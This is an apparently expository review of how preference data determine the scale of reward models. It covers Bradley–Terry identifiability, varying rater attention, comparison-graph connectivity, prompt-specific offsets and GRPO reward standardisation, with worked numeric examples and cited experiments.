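Even without a default, a near-even split has two explanations. A true gap of 0.08 with β equal to 1 gives a 52% preference, and so does a true gap of 8 with β equal to 0.01. Xing calls both comparisons hard, the first because it is close and the second because the difference is hidden. Two equally good poems might be a close comparison. A correct medical answer and a fluent one with a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph are a hidden comparison, at least for a rater who skims. The Bradley–Terry model treats both pairs as near-ties.

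Low attention also makes labels less informative, by a factor of β². Suppose there is no default and the true gap between two answers is 1 point in one direction or the other. By Xing's lower bound, a developer who wants at most a 5% chance of choosing the worse answer needs at least 4 labels when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1. As long as β isn't zero, the developer can learn which answer is better by collecting enough labels, but not how much better it is.

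If β varied at random, the errors might roughly cancel over many requests. Xing worries that raters are least attentive where the stakes are highest, because subtle deception and long-run risks are hard to spot. The learned reward would then shrink the most important gaps in particular. This is plausible, but Xing assumes it from earlier work on supervising capable AI systems rather than measuring it.

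### The cycle test and a reversed ranking

When β differs between pairs, there may be no reward function that fits the choices. Xing's exact test is to add up the log-odds around a cycle of comparisons, which is a chain that starts and ends at the same response. A reward function can reproduce all the log-odds exactly if and only if every cycle sums to zero. For a cycle of three responses, this is Thurstone's check that the two smaller gaps add up to the larger one.

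Xing's three-item example fails the test. A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. The table uses one of the sizes for which Xing checked the result, with the three pairs compared equally often.

| Pair | True gap | β | Log-odds | Choice rate | Fitted gap | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.12 | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.98 | 73% |
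| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.11 | 75% |

The log-odds of the choices from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, but a Bradley–Terry model requires them to sum to zero. Most raters choose the better item in every pair, including A over B, yet the fitted model puts B above A. B's advantage over C is easy to see, so B wins that comparison by a wide margin and its reward rises. A's advantages are harder to see, so A wins both of its comparisons narrowly. The model can't match all three choice rates and misses each by about 13 percentage points. For A against B, that is enough to reverse the order, and more labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

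Failing the test is a clear warning, but the unit can change without causing a failure. If β changes but stays the same for every pair, all the log-odds shrink or grow by the same factor, and every cycle still sums to zero. A default can also pass the test if it amounts to a fixed bonus for certain responses, such as those in a familiar format, in which case the learned reward includes the bonus.

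The two kinds of request, whose stakes differ eightfold, also pass the cycle test. Raters compare two answers to the same request, so no cycle includes both an email and a contract. If β is 2 throughout the familiar region and 0.25 throughout the unfamiliar one, every cycle within either region sums to zero.

Xing proves that no model can recover the true rewards from the three-item data without further assumptions. If there are no defaults and β can differ between pairs, any rewards that rank the items as the majorities do will fit the data. For example, true rewards of 100, 1 and 0, with β at about 0.004 for both of A's comparisons and 2 for B against C, explain the choice rates in the table as well as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 do. If defaults can also vary freely from pair to pair, the data don't even determine the order of the rewards, because any rewards will fit with some set of defaults.

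### Evidence that attention varies

Xing looked for failures of the cycle test in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The full data contain 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Cycles that giving each model a single score could not explain made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. In 2,000 simulations where cycles arose only by chance, the average share was 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of simulations reached 4.2%.

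The result is statistically solid but small. Using a single score per model loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. The evidence weakens to a p-value of 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each model. Xing acknowledges that uneven attention may not be the cause, since the votes combine many people and prompts, and mixing people with different tastes can produce cycles by itself. The small loss could reassure a developer about giving each model a single score, but not about the unit, because a change in β that affects an entire region produces no cycles.

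The other case study measures β more directly, in a task where the experimenters knew the true gap. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Xing estimated each participant's β, which is how fast their log-odds of choosing correctly rose with the gap. β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. At a gap of one step, the least consistent participant would be right about 61% of the time and the most consistent about 94%.

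Gaze behaved somewhat like a default. Each extra second looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at a bar they have already decided to choose. Response times provided information about the size of the gap that a single choice did not, and they are one possible source of evidence from outside the choices.

The angle study didn't test judgments of chatbot answers, and its sixfold range is between people rather than kinds of request. The tired train travellers are better evidence of variation within the same people, since their β fell to about a third in a single sitting. Together the two studies make a constant β hard to believe. Neither shows how much β changes between familiar and unfamiliar requests, and measuring that would require knowing the true gaps.

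### Could a network learn β from context?

Developers don't have to assume that β is constant. A neural network could learn from the request itself that contracts are harder to judge than emails, and correct for the extra noise in those choices.

Two networks trained on the earlier example show the problem with this. One outputs the true gaps, 1 and 8, with β equal to 2 and 0.25. The other outputs gaps of 2 and 2, with β equal to 1 for both. Both predict an 88% preference on every pair, so they have the same loss on the training labels and on any new labels. If training settles on one of them, it is because of the network's design or its penalties.

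Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, built a network of this kind. It estimates a noise scale for each prompt, which serves as 1/β, and they used it to train a language model directly on comparisons. Estimating the scale for each prompt seems to help. With another reward model as the judge, their model beat a standard one 65% of the time on 800 test prompts, compared with 57% for a version that used the same scale for every prompt.

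But they do not claim to have found the true noise. They note that, for each prompt, choices determine only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise. Their network fits its scale using additional information, labels that record how strongly raters preferred one response. They prove that even with these labels, the network can assign a larger scale to one prompt than another merely because its responses vary more in length, unless they correct for length. They also confine the scale to between 0.5 and 2 and penalise departures from 1. Those limits may be sensible for training, but they allow a ratio of at most four between two prompts, so the network could not represent an eightfold difference even if one existed.

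Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the reward scale even when the model learns the noise separately for each response. They add labels that grade single responses against fixed thresholds.

A more promising version of the reply restricts how β can vary. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a model by the economists He and Natenzon in which the probability of a choice depends on the reward gap divided by a distance between the two options. This distance takes the place of 1/β. It must satisfy the triangle inequality, so if A is easy to compare with B, and B with C, then A cannot be arbitrarily hard to compare with C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that this restriction can be tested when people have compared every pair, because it implies a particular form of transitivity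 in the choice rates.

The restriction can narrow the possible ratios between true gaps. Suppose the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C, and 0.5 for A over C, and take each distance to be the true gap divided by the log-odds. The triangle inequality then requires the gap between A and B to be three to five times the gap between B and C. Without it, any positive ratio would fit. Xing's three-item example, which changes the last log-odds from 0.5 to 0.4, violates the inequality whatever the gaps are, so a developer who accepts the restriction can rule out cases like it.

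The restriction helps only where comparisons connect the options. If raters never compare an answer about an email with an answer about a contract, a developer can multiply every true reward and every distance in the contract region by eight without changing any choice rate or violating the triangle inequality there. Setting β to 1 everywhere also assumes something about difficulty, and the choices support that assumption no better than an eightfold difference.

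## Does the scale depend on which comparisons were collected?

Even if choice consistency never varied and the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true, the choices would determine the reward gap between two options only if a chain of comparisons linked them. If raters compare A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two, whether or not anyone compares A with C. The comparison graph has a point for each option and a line between any two that raters compared. The choices determine the gaps within each connected part of this graph, but not between parts.

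In an invented example, a prompt asks for an explanation of compound interest. Raters compare three brief answers with each other and three detailed answers with each other, but never a brief answer with a detailed one. In each group, the rewards for the best, middle and worst answers are one point apart. The rewards could be 1, 0 and −1 in both groups, or the detailed answers could instead have rewards of 101, 100 and 99. Both versions give the same probability for every choice the raters faced, so even unlimited labels for these comparisons would not determine the offset between the groups.

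Training still produces an offset between the two groups. If a developer gives each answer its own reward and adds a small penalty on squared rewards, both groups get 1, 0 and −1, because the penalty is smallest when each group averages zero. If every detailed answer is better than every brief one, these rewards put three of the nine brief–detailed pairs in the wrong order and tie another three.

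*Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a more damaging case in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The original model produces only answers a and b, so all the comparisons are between those two. People prefer a to b and would strongly prefer either to a third answer, c, which never appears in the data. A trained model can then have a lower DPO loss than the original while mostly producing c.

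### How a neural network fills the gaps

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that preference data for language models cover only a limited number of prompt–response pairs and include few of the possible comparisons among them. A reward model can still score any answer because it computes rewards from features that many answers share.

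Suppose the brief answers have 100, 200 and 300 words, the detailed ones have 400, 500 and 600, and raters prefer the longer answer in each group. A model that uses only length will learn that 100 extra words are worth one point. It will then score the 400-word answer one point higher than the 300-word answer, although nobody compared them. This assumes that extra length is worth as much between the groups as within them, which might well be true.

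But suppose every detailed answer also includes a worked example and no brief answer does. Raters never chose between an answer with an example and one without, so any value for an example fits the labels equally well. A penalty on large weights would set that value to zero. The developer would still see a gap of one point between the 300-word and 400-word answers, when the true gap could be five points in either direction.

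*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that when raters provide only choices, learning the strength of preferences depends entirely on how the model generalises between comparisons. Zhao recommends reading the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation, whose reward represents whatever raters responded to in the data they saw. Until someone compares brief answers with detailed ones, the difference in their rewards reflects an assumption built into the network rather than a measurement.

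### Weak links need more data

Comparisons can also link answers only weakly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measures the strength of these links with a quantity called connectivity. For any two reward functions the model could represent, the paper divides how much they disagree about the reward gaps between answers in the training comparisons by how much they disagree on the test answers. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all such pairs. If it is zero, two functions can agree on every training comparison and still disagree on the test answers.

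When each answer has its own reward and all answers count equally in testing, connectivity is the number of answers times the *Fiedler value* of the comparison graph, a standard measure of how hard the graph is to split in two. For four answers, the formula gives these values:

| How the comparisons are divided | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All six pairs equally often | 2.67 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D equally often | 0.78 |
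| A–B and C–D 49.5% each, B–C 1% | 0.04 |
| A–B and C–D only | 0 |

Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared error of the learned gaps, and this bound is inversely proportional to connectivity. The bound also typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving connectivity requires about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Whether the learned gap puts two answers in the right order also depends on the *margin*, the size of the true gap between them. The order is correct whenever the error in the learned gap is smaller than the margin.

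Connectivity also depends on the network. A more flexible network can represent more reward functions, so at least as many of them can agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. The shared features linked the brief and detailed answers only because the model was too rigid to score the two groups independently.

In an experiment with 16 artificial items and known rewards, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they sampled the losing response. Connectivity was about 3.3 when they sampled it uniformly, 0.03 when they strongly favoured low-reward items and 0.006 when they strongly favoured high-reward ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and high connectivity did not guarantee that it would be good. Sampling to maximise connectivity helped only when the gaps between true rewards were large. Spacing the true rewards evenly, which widened the smallest gaps, also improved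 accuracy, mainly when there were few comparisons.

They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
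| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the weak results of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to poor connectivity, since both emphasise safety. This is plausible, but there are only four data sets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The absolute connectivity values are also hard to interpret. Connectivity is defined to be 1 when the training and test comparisons have the same distribution, yet it is 0.0009 between UltraFeedback's training data and its own test set. Accuracy here means choosing the same answer as another reward model, so it tests the order of rewards and provides little evidence about their unit.

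### When no reward function fits the choices

If the Bradley–Terry model is false, the gaps depend on how the comparisons were collected, even when the graph is well connected. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the standard training loss equals a constant plus an average of the errors on each pair, weighted by how often raters compared that pair. Each error is the KL divergence between the real choice rate and the fitted one, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are equal. Training therefore finds a *projection*, the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choices, with the most frequently compared pairs counting most.

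If some reward function matches every choice rate, all the errors can be zero, so the weights make no difference. Otherwise, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, and the weights determine which pair is fitted less closely.

If raters had a fixed 27% chance of picking the worse of two answers, however much worse it was, then for three answers ranked A, B, C from best to worst, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and A over C would all be about 1. No reward function fits all three, because the reward gaps for the first two pairs must add up to the gap for the third.

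A least-squares fit, which minimises the weighted squared errors in the log-odds, keeps the arithmetic simple. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses an equal-weight version, which gives definite scores even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. If raters compare A with C w times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the fitted gap between A and C is 2(1 + w)/(1 + 2w). This formula does not cover the lopsided collections in the last two rows of the table.

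| Pairs compared | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three equally often | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Almost entirely A–C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A–B and A–C only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B–C and A–C only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The usual Bradley–Terry loss behaves the same way, though it gives an A-to-C gap of about 1.37 instead of 4/3 when all pairs are equally common.

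The first three rows differ only in their unit, which is harmless if these are the only answers. But suppose the choice rates are the same for cookery and tax answers, and the developer collected neighbouring pairs in cookery and mostly A–C pairs in tax. The best cookery answer would then lead the worst by 2 points, and the best tax answer would lead by about 1. This difference comes entirely from how the developer chose the pairs.

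In the last two rows, the ratios also change. If raters never compare B with C, B gets the same reward as C, so any lottery with some chance of A beats getting B for certain. If they never compare A with B, B gets the same reward as A and beats every lottery between A and C. Both fits are perfect, and two pairs can't form a cycle of comparisons that could be used to detect the problem.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a general result of this kind for pairs of responses drawn from a single language model. They first show that the best fit gives the correct average win rate for each response against responses from that model. When all three answers are equally common, the usual loss gives A a 66.5% chance of beating B and a 79.7% chance of beating C. Both figures are wrong, but their average, 73.1%, is correct.

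If the language model starts producing C more often than B, the average of A's two fitted rates rises above 73.1% but A's real win rate does not change, so the old rewards are no longer the best fit. By the theorem, whenever the best Bradley–Terry fit gets the choice rate wrong for some pair, another sampling distribution over the same responses leads to different rewards.

The theorem doesn't quantify the differences between the projections. They are small when log-odds sum to nearly zero around cycles, as they did in the Chatbot Arena votes.

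Pukdee and colleagues also tested how more data affects the errors when the Bradley–Terry model is false. They added cycles to the choice rates of their artificial items without changing which Bradley–Terry model fit best. Between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, the error in the learned rewards fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the average error in the predicted choice rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Without the cycles, the error in the choice rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points. More comparisons therefore brought the rewards closer to those of the best-fitting model but left much of the misfit in place. The experiment kept the frequency of each pair fixed, so it did not test whether the best-fitting model changes with the sampling, and that claim rests on the proofs.

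How often each pair of responses is compared can matter even when the Bradley–Terry model is true, if the network can't represent the true reward. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The language model has one adjustable parameter, and small changes to it can only raise the first response's learned reward and lower the second's by the same amount, or the reverse. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, training raises the first's learned reward to match them and so lowers the second's. The second response, which is the best, then gets the lowest learned reward, and the trained model has a lower expected true reward than the model it started from, even with unlimited data.

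Large networks are much less constrained than this, so the data leave more differences in reward undetermined. A more rigid network fills in more of these, but it may distort the differences between options that raters did compare.

### Would more varied comparisons solve the problem?

If no comparisons link two groups of answers, collecting more varied comparisons fixes the problem. When raters are split almost evenly between a brief answer and a detailed one, 400 comparisons of that pair estimate the offset between the brief and detailed groups with a standard error of 0.1 points. Comparing several such pairs, with lengths and other features varied, would also show how much a worked example adds to the reward.

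Measuring the gap between answers of very different quality takes more comparisons. If raters prefer one answer 99.9% of the time, a gap of 6.9 points, the same precision takes about 100,000 direct comparisons. Comparing neighboring answers in a series, each about a point better than the last, takes only about 25,000 in total. But this method assumes that the total gap equals the sum of the smaller gaps. In the A–B–C example, adding the A-to-B and B-to-C gaps gives 2, while comparing A with C directly gives 1.

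When the model is false, collecting more varied comparisons only changes which projection the developer gets. Adding A–C comparisons to a data set that had none moves the A-to-C gap from 2 towards 4/3, and adding still more moves it towards 1. Each value is exact for its mixture of comparisons, so the differences are not sampling error that more labels could remove.

When every pair has equal weight, the fitted gap between two answers depends on which other answers are on the list. Adding one near-copy of B raises the least-squares gap between A and C from 1.33 to 1.5, and with ten versions of B it is 1.83. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a near-copy should not significantly change the learned reward function, and shows that one reward-learning algorithm fails this requirement.

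Sampling pairs as they will occur in use makes sense if developers want to predict choices there. But, as Zhao notes, training a language model on the reward can change the distribution of future comparisons. To keep the pairs matched to use, developers would have to collect new comparisons and refit the reward as training proceeds, and the size of a reward point could change with each refit.

Munos and colleagues suggest replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people will choose. They describe it as essentially unaffected by the sampling distribution. This seems right for pairs that raters compare often enough, since a sufficiently flexible preference model can assign 73% to all three pairs at once. The model still has to generalise to pairs that raters never compare. It also doesn't assign each response a single reward, so it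 can't be used to determine whether B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C.

Developers can instead make the Bradley–Terry model true by design. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, such as a good and a bad generator. The learned reward is then the logarithm of the response's probability under the good source divided by its probability under the bad one. Suppose the good source cites evidence in 60% of its answers and the bad one in 20%. An answer that cites evidence then scores about 1.8 points higher than one that doesn't. If the developer switches to a bad source that cites evidence in only 5% of its answers, the difference grows to about 3.3 points. The model fits perfectly in both cases, but the size of the difference depends on the developer's choice of sources, so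 it can change even when nobody's view of citations does.

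## Can reward scores for different prompts be compared?

Raters almost always compare two responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph falls apart into one piece per prompt. No choice links an answer about compound interest with an answer about a sore knee, which leaves the offset between the two prompts free. The proof takes two lines. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the response y, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

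r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the training loss. A developer could add 1,000 points to every answer to questions about knees without affecting either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) groups reward functions into classes whose members differ only by such offsets. Comparisons can at best identify the class, not which reward function within it is correct.

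A prompt-specific multiplier, by contrast, changes the gaps between rewards. Tripling the rewards for one prompt turns a predicted preference of 73% into one of 95%, and enough labels would show which prediction is right. One check is whether the model is calibrated, meaning that people choose the favoured response 75% of the time when it predicts 75%. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly but not perfectly with their benchmark accuracy. A developer would have to check each kind of prompt separately, because true rates of 65% on one topic and 85% on another could average to 75% and make the model look calibrated overall.

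Even perfect calibration on every prompt would determine the multiplier only in log-odds. A learned reward could still differ from the true reward by an arbitrary offset on each prompt and by a factor of β, which may vary between prompts, as it did between the emails and the contracts.

### Which uses need more than the order within a prompt?

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) describes three main uses of reward models: guiding a language model as it answers, curating training data, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers also average reward scores to compare language models. These uses depend on the reward scale to different degrees.

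| Use | Prompt-specific offset | Prompt-specific multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt | No effect | No effect |
| Keeping the top-scoring answers from many prompts | Can change which answers stay | Can change which answers stay |
| Training with a KL penalty | No effect on the best trained model | Acts as a different penalty weight |
| Comparing models' average scores on the same prompts | Cancels | Changes how much each prompt counts |
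| Comparing models' average scores on different prompts | Can change the winner | Can change the winner |

Filtering is the clearest example of a use that needs the offset. Suppose four haikus score 4, 3, 2 and 1, four answers to a tax question score 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and a developer keeps the best half of the pool. Three haikus and one tax answer stay. If the tax scores were all 2 points higher, two of each would stay. The order within each prompt wouldn't change, so a benchmark that only compares answers to the same prompt would give the same result for both sets of scores.

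When two language models answer the same prompts, adding an offset to one prompt's rewards raises both models' averages equally, but multiplying those rewards can change which model leads. A model that leads by 2 points on an email and trails by 1 on a contract leads by half a point on average, but it trails by an average of 3 if the contract rewards are multiplied by eight. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, converts the scores for each prompt into ranks before averaging over prompts, because its reward models have very different score ranges. Ranks remove both offsets and multipliers, but they count a narrow win the same as a large one.

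Offsets matter again if the models answer different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) made 20 random assignments, each giving five language models different mixes of prompts. The ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the assignments, depending on the reward model. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's offset did not clearly bring the ranking closer to a separate judge's ranking.

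### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, write p(y) for the probability that the trained model gives response y, and p₀(y) for the reference model's probability. Training maximises the expected reward minus the penalty:

Σ p(y) r(y) − λ Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

The best p follows in a few steps.

1. Define q(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z is the sum of p₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) over all responses. Dividing by Z makes the values of q add up to 1.
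2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = λ log(q(y) / p₀(y)) + λ log Z.
3. Put this in place of r(y) in the first formula. The terms in p₀ cancel, which leaves λ log Z − λ Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)).
4. The trained model has no influence on Z, and the remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and q, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The best model is therefore p = q.

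The best model's probability for a response is proportional to the reference probability times e^(r/λ). Adding an offset c to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies each of these terms by e^(c/λ). The normalizing constant Z is multiplied by the same factor, so the offset cancels. The offset is harmless even for a network that cannot reach the optimum on every prompt, because it adds the same amount to the objective whatever the network does. This no longer holds if the model can influence which prompts it receives.

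Multiplying the reward by m turns e^(r/λ) into e^(mr/λ), which has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight λ by m. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and λ = 0.5. The trained model's odds for the higher-scoring answer are e², so it gives that answer 88% of the time. With m = 3, the odds are e⁶ and the share is 99.75%.

In the email and contract example, the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by β, which is 2 for emails and 0.25 for contracts. Training on the learned reward with λ = 1 has the same effect as training on the true reward with a penalty weight of 0.5 for emails and 4 for contracts. Changing λ scales both weights by the same factor, so the weight for contracts stays eight times the weight for emails.

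DPO also doesn't measure the offsets. It represents the reward as λ log(p/p₀), and *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that this selects the reward for which Z equals 1 from each class of equivalent rewards. This selection follows from the rule that probabilities sum to one, so it provides no evidence about which prompts have better answers.

An offset does not move the optimum, but it can make the optimum harder to reach. Many training algorithms sample answers and increase the probability of each in proportion to its reward. If two answers have rewards of 101 and 100, the algorithm makes large, nearly equal increases to both probabilities, and sampling noise can hide the one-point difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* makes this point about the unstable training of earlier methods. To reduce the noise, developers usually subtract a baseline from the rewards for each prompt.

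### What standardising within a group discards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). The subtraction removes the offset, and the division removes the multiplier.

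*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when GRPO normalizes the rewards of two samples, it keeps only the sign of the gap between them. Rewards of 0 and 1 become −1 and +1, and so do rewards of 0 and 8. Larger groups keep the relative spacing of the rewards but not their scale, so 0, 1 and 5 give a different result from 0, 4 and 5 but the same result as 0, 8 and 40.

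Dividing each prompt's reward scores by their standard deviation replaces the assumption that noise is the same for every prompt with the assumption that the spread of answers matters equally for every prompt. The difference between two almost equally good poems then affects training as much as the difference between a safe and a dangerous dose. The spread also depends on what the language model currently writes, so the amount of reward that one rescaled point represents changes as training makes the model's answers more alike.

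If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting only the mean makes training maximize the success rate p. Dividing by the standard deviation as well multiplies each small gain in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). These weighted gains add up to 2 arcsin √p, which is the quantity GRPO maximizes according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%, so a small improvement on a question the model gets right 99% of the time counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it gets right half the time.

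*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, a version without the division. In its experiments, Dr. GRPO preserved accuracy on mathematics and made wrong answers shorter. But Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, and that change is the more likely reason for the shorter answers.

Losing the scale of rewards can make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model samples two forecasts, 90% and 99%. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The 99% forecast scores 0.10 higher than the other if the event happens and 2.30 lower if it doesn't, so its expected reward is 0.14 lower. After standardisation, it gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, an average of +0.8, so training favours it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this kind of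 overconfidence in models trained with GRPO on uncertain outcomes, and calibrated forecasts when the division by the standard deviation was removed.

Standardisation also magnifies errors in learned rewards. If two answers are equally good but the reward model mistakenly scores them 0.05 apart, standardisation enlarges that gap to the size of a real difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a Bradley–Terry style reward and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the model's win rate rose from 57.0% to 61.2% on the AlpacaEval benchmark and from 61% to 68% on creative writing, and its answers were slightly more varied. On mathematics problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards, the division made little difference.

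*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks for reasoning models, helps reconcile the mathematics results. Removing the division by the standard deviation helped when the rewards in a group were nearly all the same, as they are on easy questions, and changed little when their spread stayed high. If the standard deviation is similar for every prompt, dividing by it rescales all the rewards by roughly the same factor.

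Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also make results worse. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools with two rewards, one for correctness and one for format. With standard GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format. Without the division, none did, averaged over five runs, and overall accuracy was about a point lower. Normalising each reward separately gave the best results, with 81% correct format and the highest accuracy. When a developer adds several rewards together, their relative units matter, and leaving the raw units in place is no safer than standardising the sum.

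Removing the division does not remove every bias from the estimate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) considers groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, since the model learns nothing from the others. In such groups, comparison with the group mean overstates the value of a correct answer to a very easy question. Standardisation rescales this bias but does not remove it. Dropping the division still seems justified for a single learned reward because it stops the algorithm from magnifying noise, though the remaining multipliers are only as trustworthy as the reward model's log-odds.

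### Selecting answers from a mixed pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested using reward scores to select from a pool of responses to many prompts, the use that depends most directly on offsets. Their protocol, Poolwise, keeps the highest-scoring fraction of the pool (30% in the main experiments) and measures the quality of that set by outside ratings. It separately reports how often the reward model correctly orders two responses to the same prompt.

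They trained reward models on HelpSteer, a data set in which annotators rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The experiment relies on splitting the usual regression loss in two. For one prompt, let each response's error be its score minus its rating. The average squared error then equals the spread of the errors around their mean plus the square of

mean score − mean rating

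The spread part of the loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, as the Bradley–Terry loss does. The squared difference of means determines the offset, the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. One group of models trained on both parts, a second trained on both but with the mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and a third trained on the spread alone, which left its offsets free.

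All three used the same base models, training responses, number of updates and random seeds, with five seeds at each of two sizes. They learned from 5,239 prompts, and the researchers tested them on 1,123 others. The table gives the averages for the larger size, 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training | Mean rating of kept responses | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt means | 3.345 | 75.3% |
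| Shuffled prompt means | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| No prompt means | 3.226 | 76.1% |

Training with the correct prompt means improved the selected set by 0.118 rating points over training without means, with an interval from 0.072 to 0.160, and by 0.111 points over training with shuffled means. The gain over training without means was positive for every seed. Random selection would score 2.850, so this gain is nearly a third of the improvement that models trained without means made over random selection. Those models were the best at ordering responses within a prompt but selected the worst set. At 0.6 billion parameters, training with the correct means gained 0.095 points over training without means, and the models trained without means again had the highest accuracy within prompts.

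A developer who picked the reward model with the best within-prompt accuracy would have picked the wrong one for this task. The accuracy differences are at most 1.4 percentage points, which is too small to show that better ordering harms selection.

A second experiment used preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a successor data set, and added models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Models with correct means beat the Bradley–Terry models by 0.180 points when selecting from HelpSteer responses. The means may not explain the whole gap, because the models with correct means also ordered responses within prompts slightly better. Models with shuffled means are a closer control. Models with correct means beat them by 0.078 points when selecting from the pool, but by only 0.021 points, a difference compatible with zero, when choosing the best of four answers to one prompt.

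### Subtracting the offset makes selection worse

If the offsets in existing reward models are arbitrary, removing them should improve selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on six published reward models with seven to eight billion parameters each. For each prompt, they generated twelve reference responses with two small language models and subtracted the references' average score from each candidate's score. This *centring* doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked.

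For all six reward models, the average rating of the kept responses on 378 HelpSteer prompts fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, from starting averages between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, so the reward model with the largest drop lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance. Ratings fell at every retention rate from 10% to 70%. With two commercial models as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the average fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

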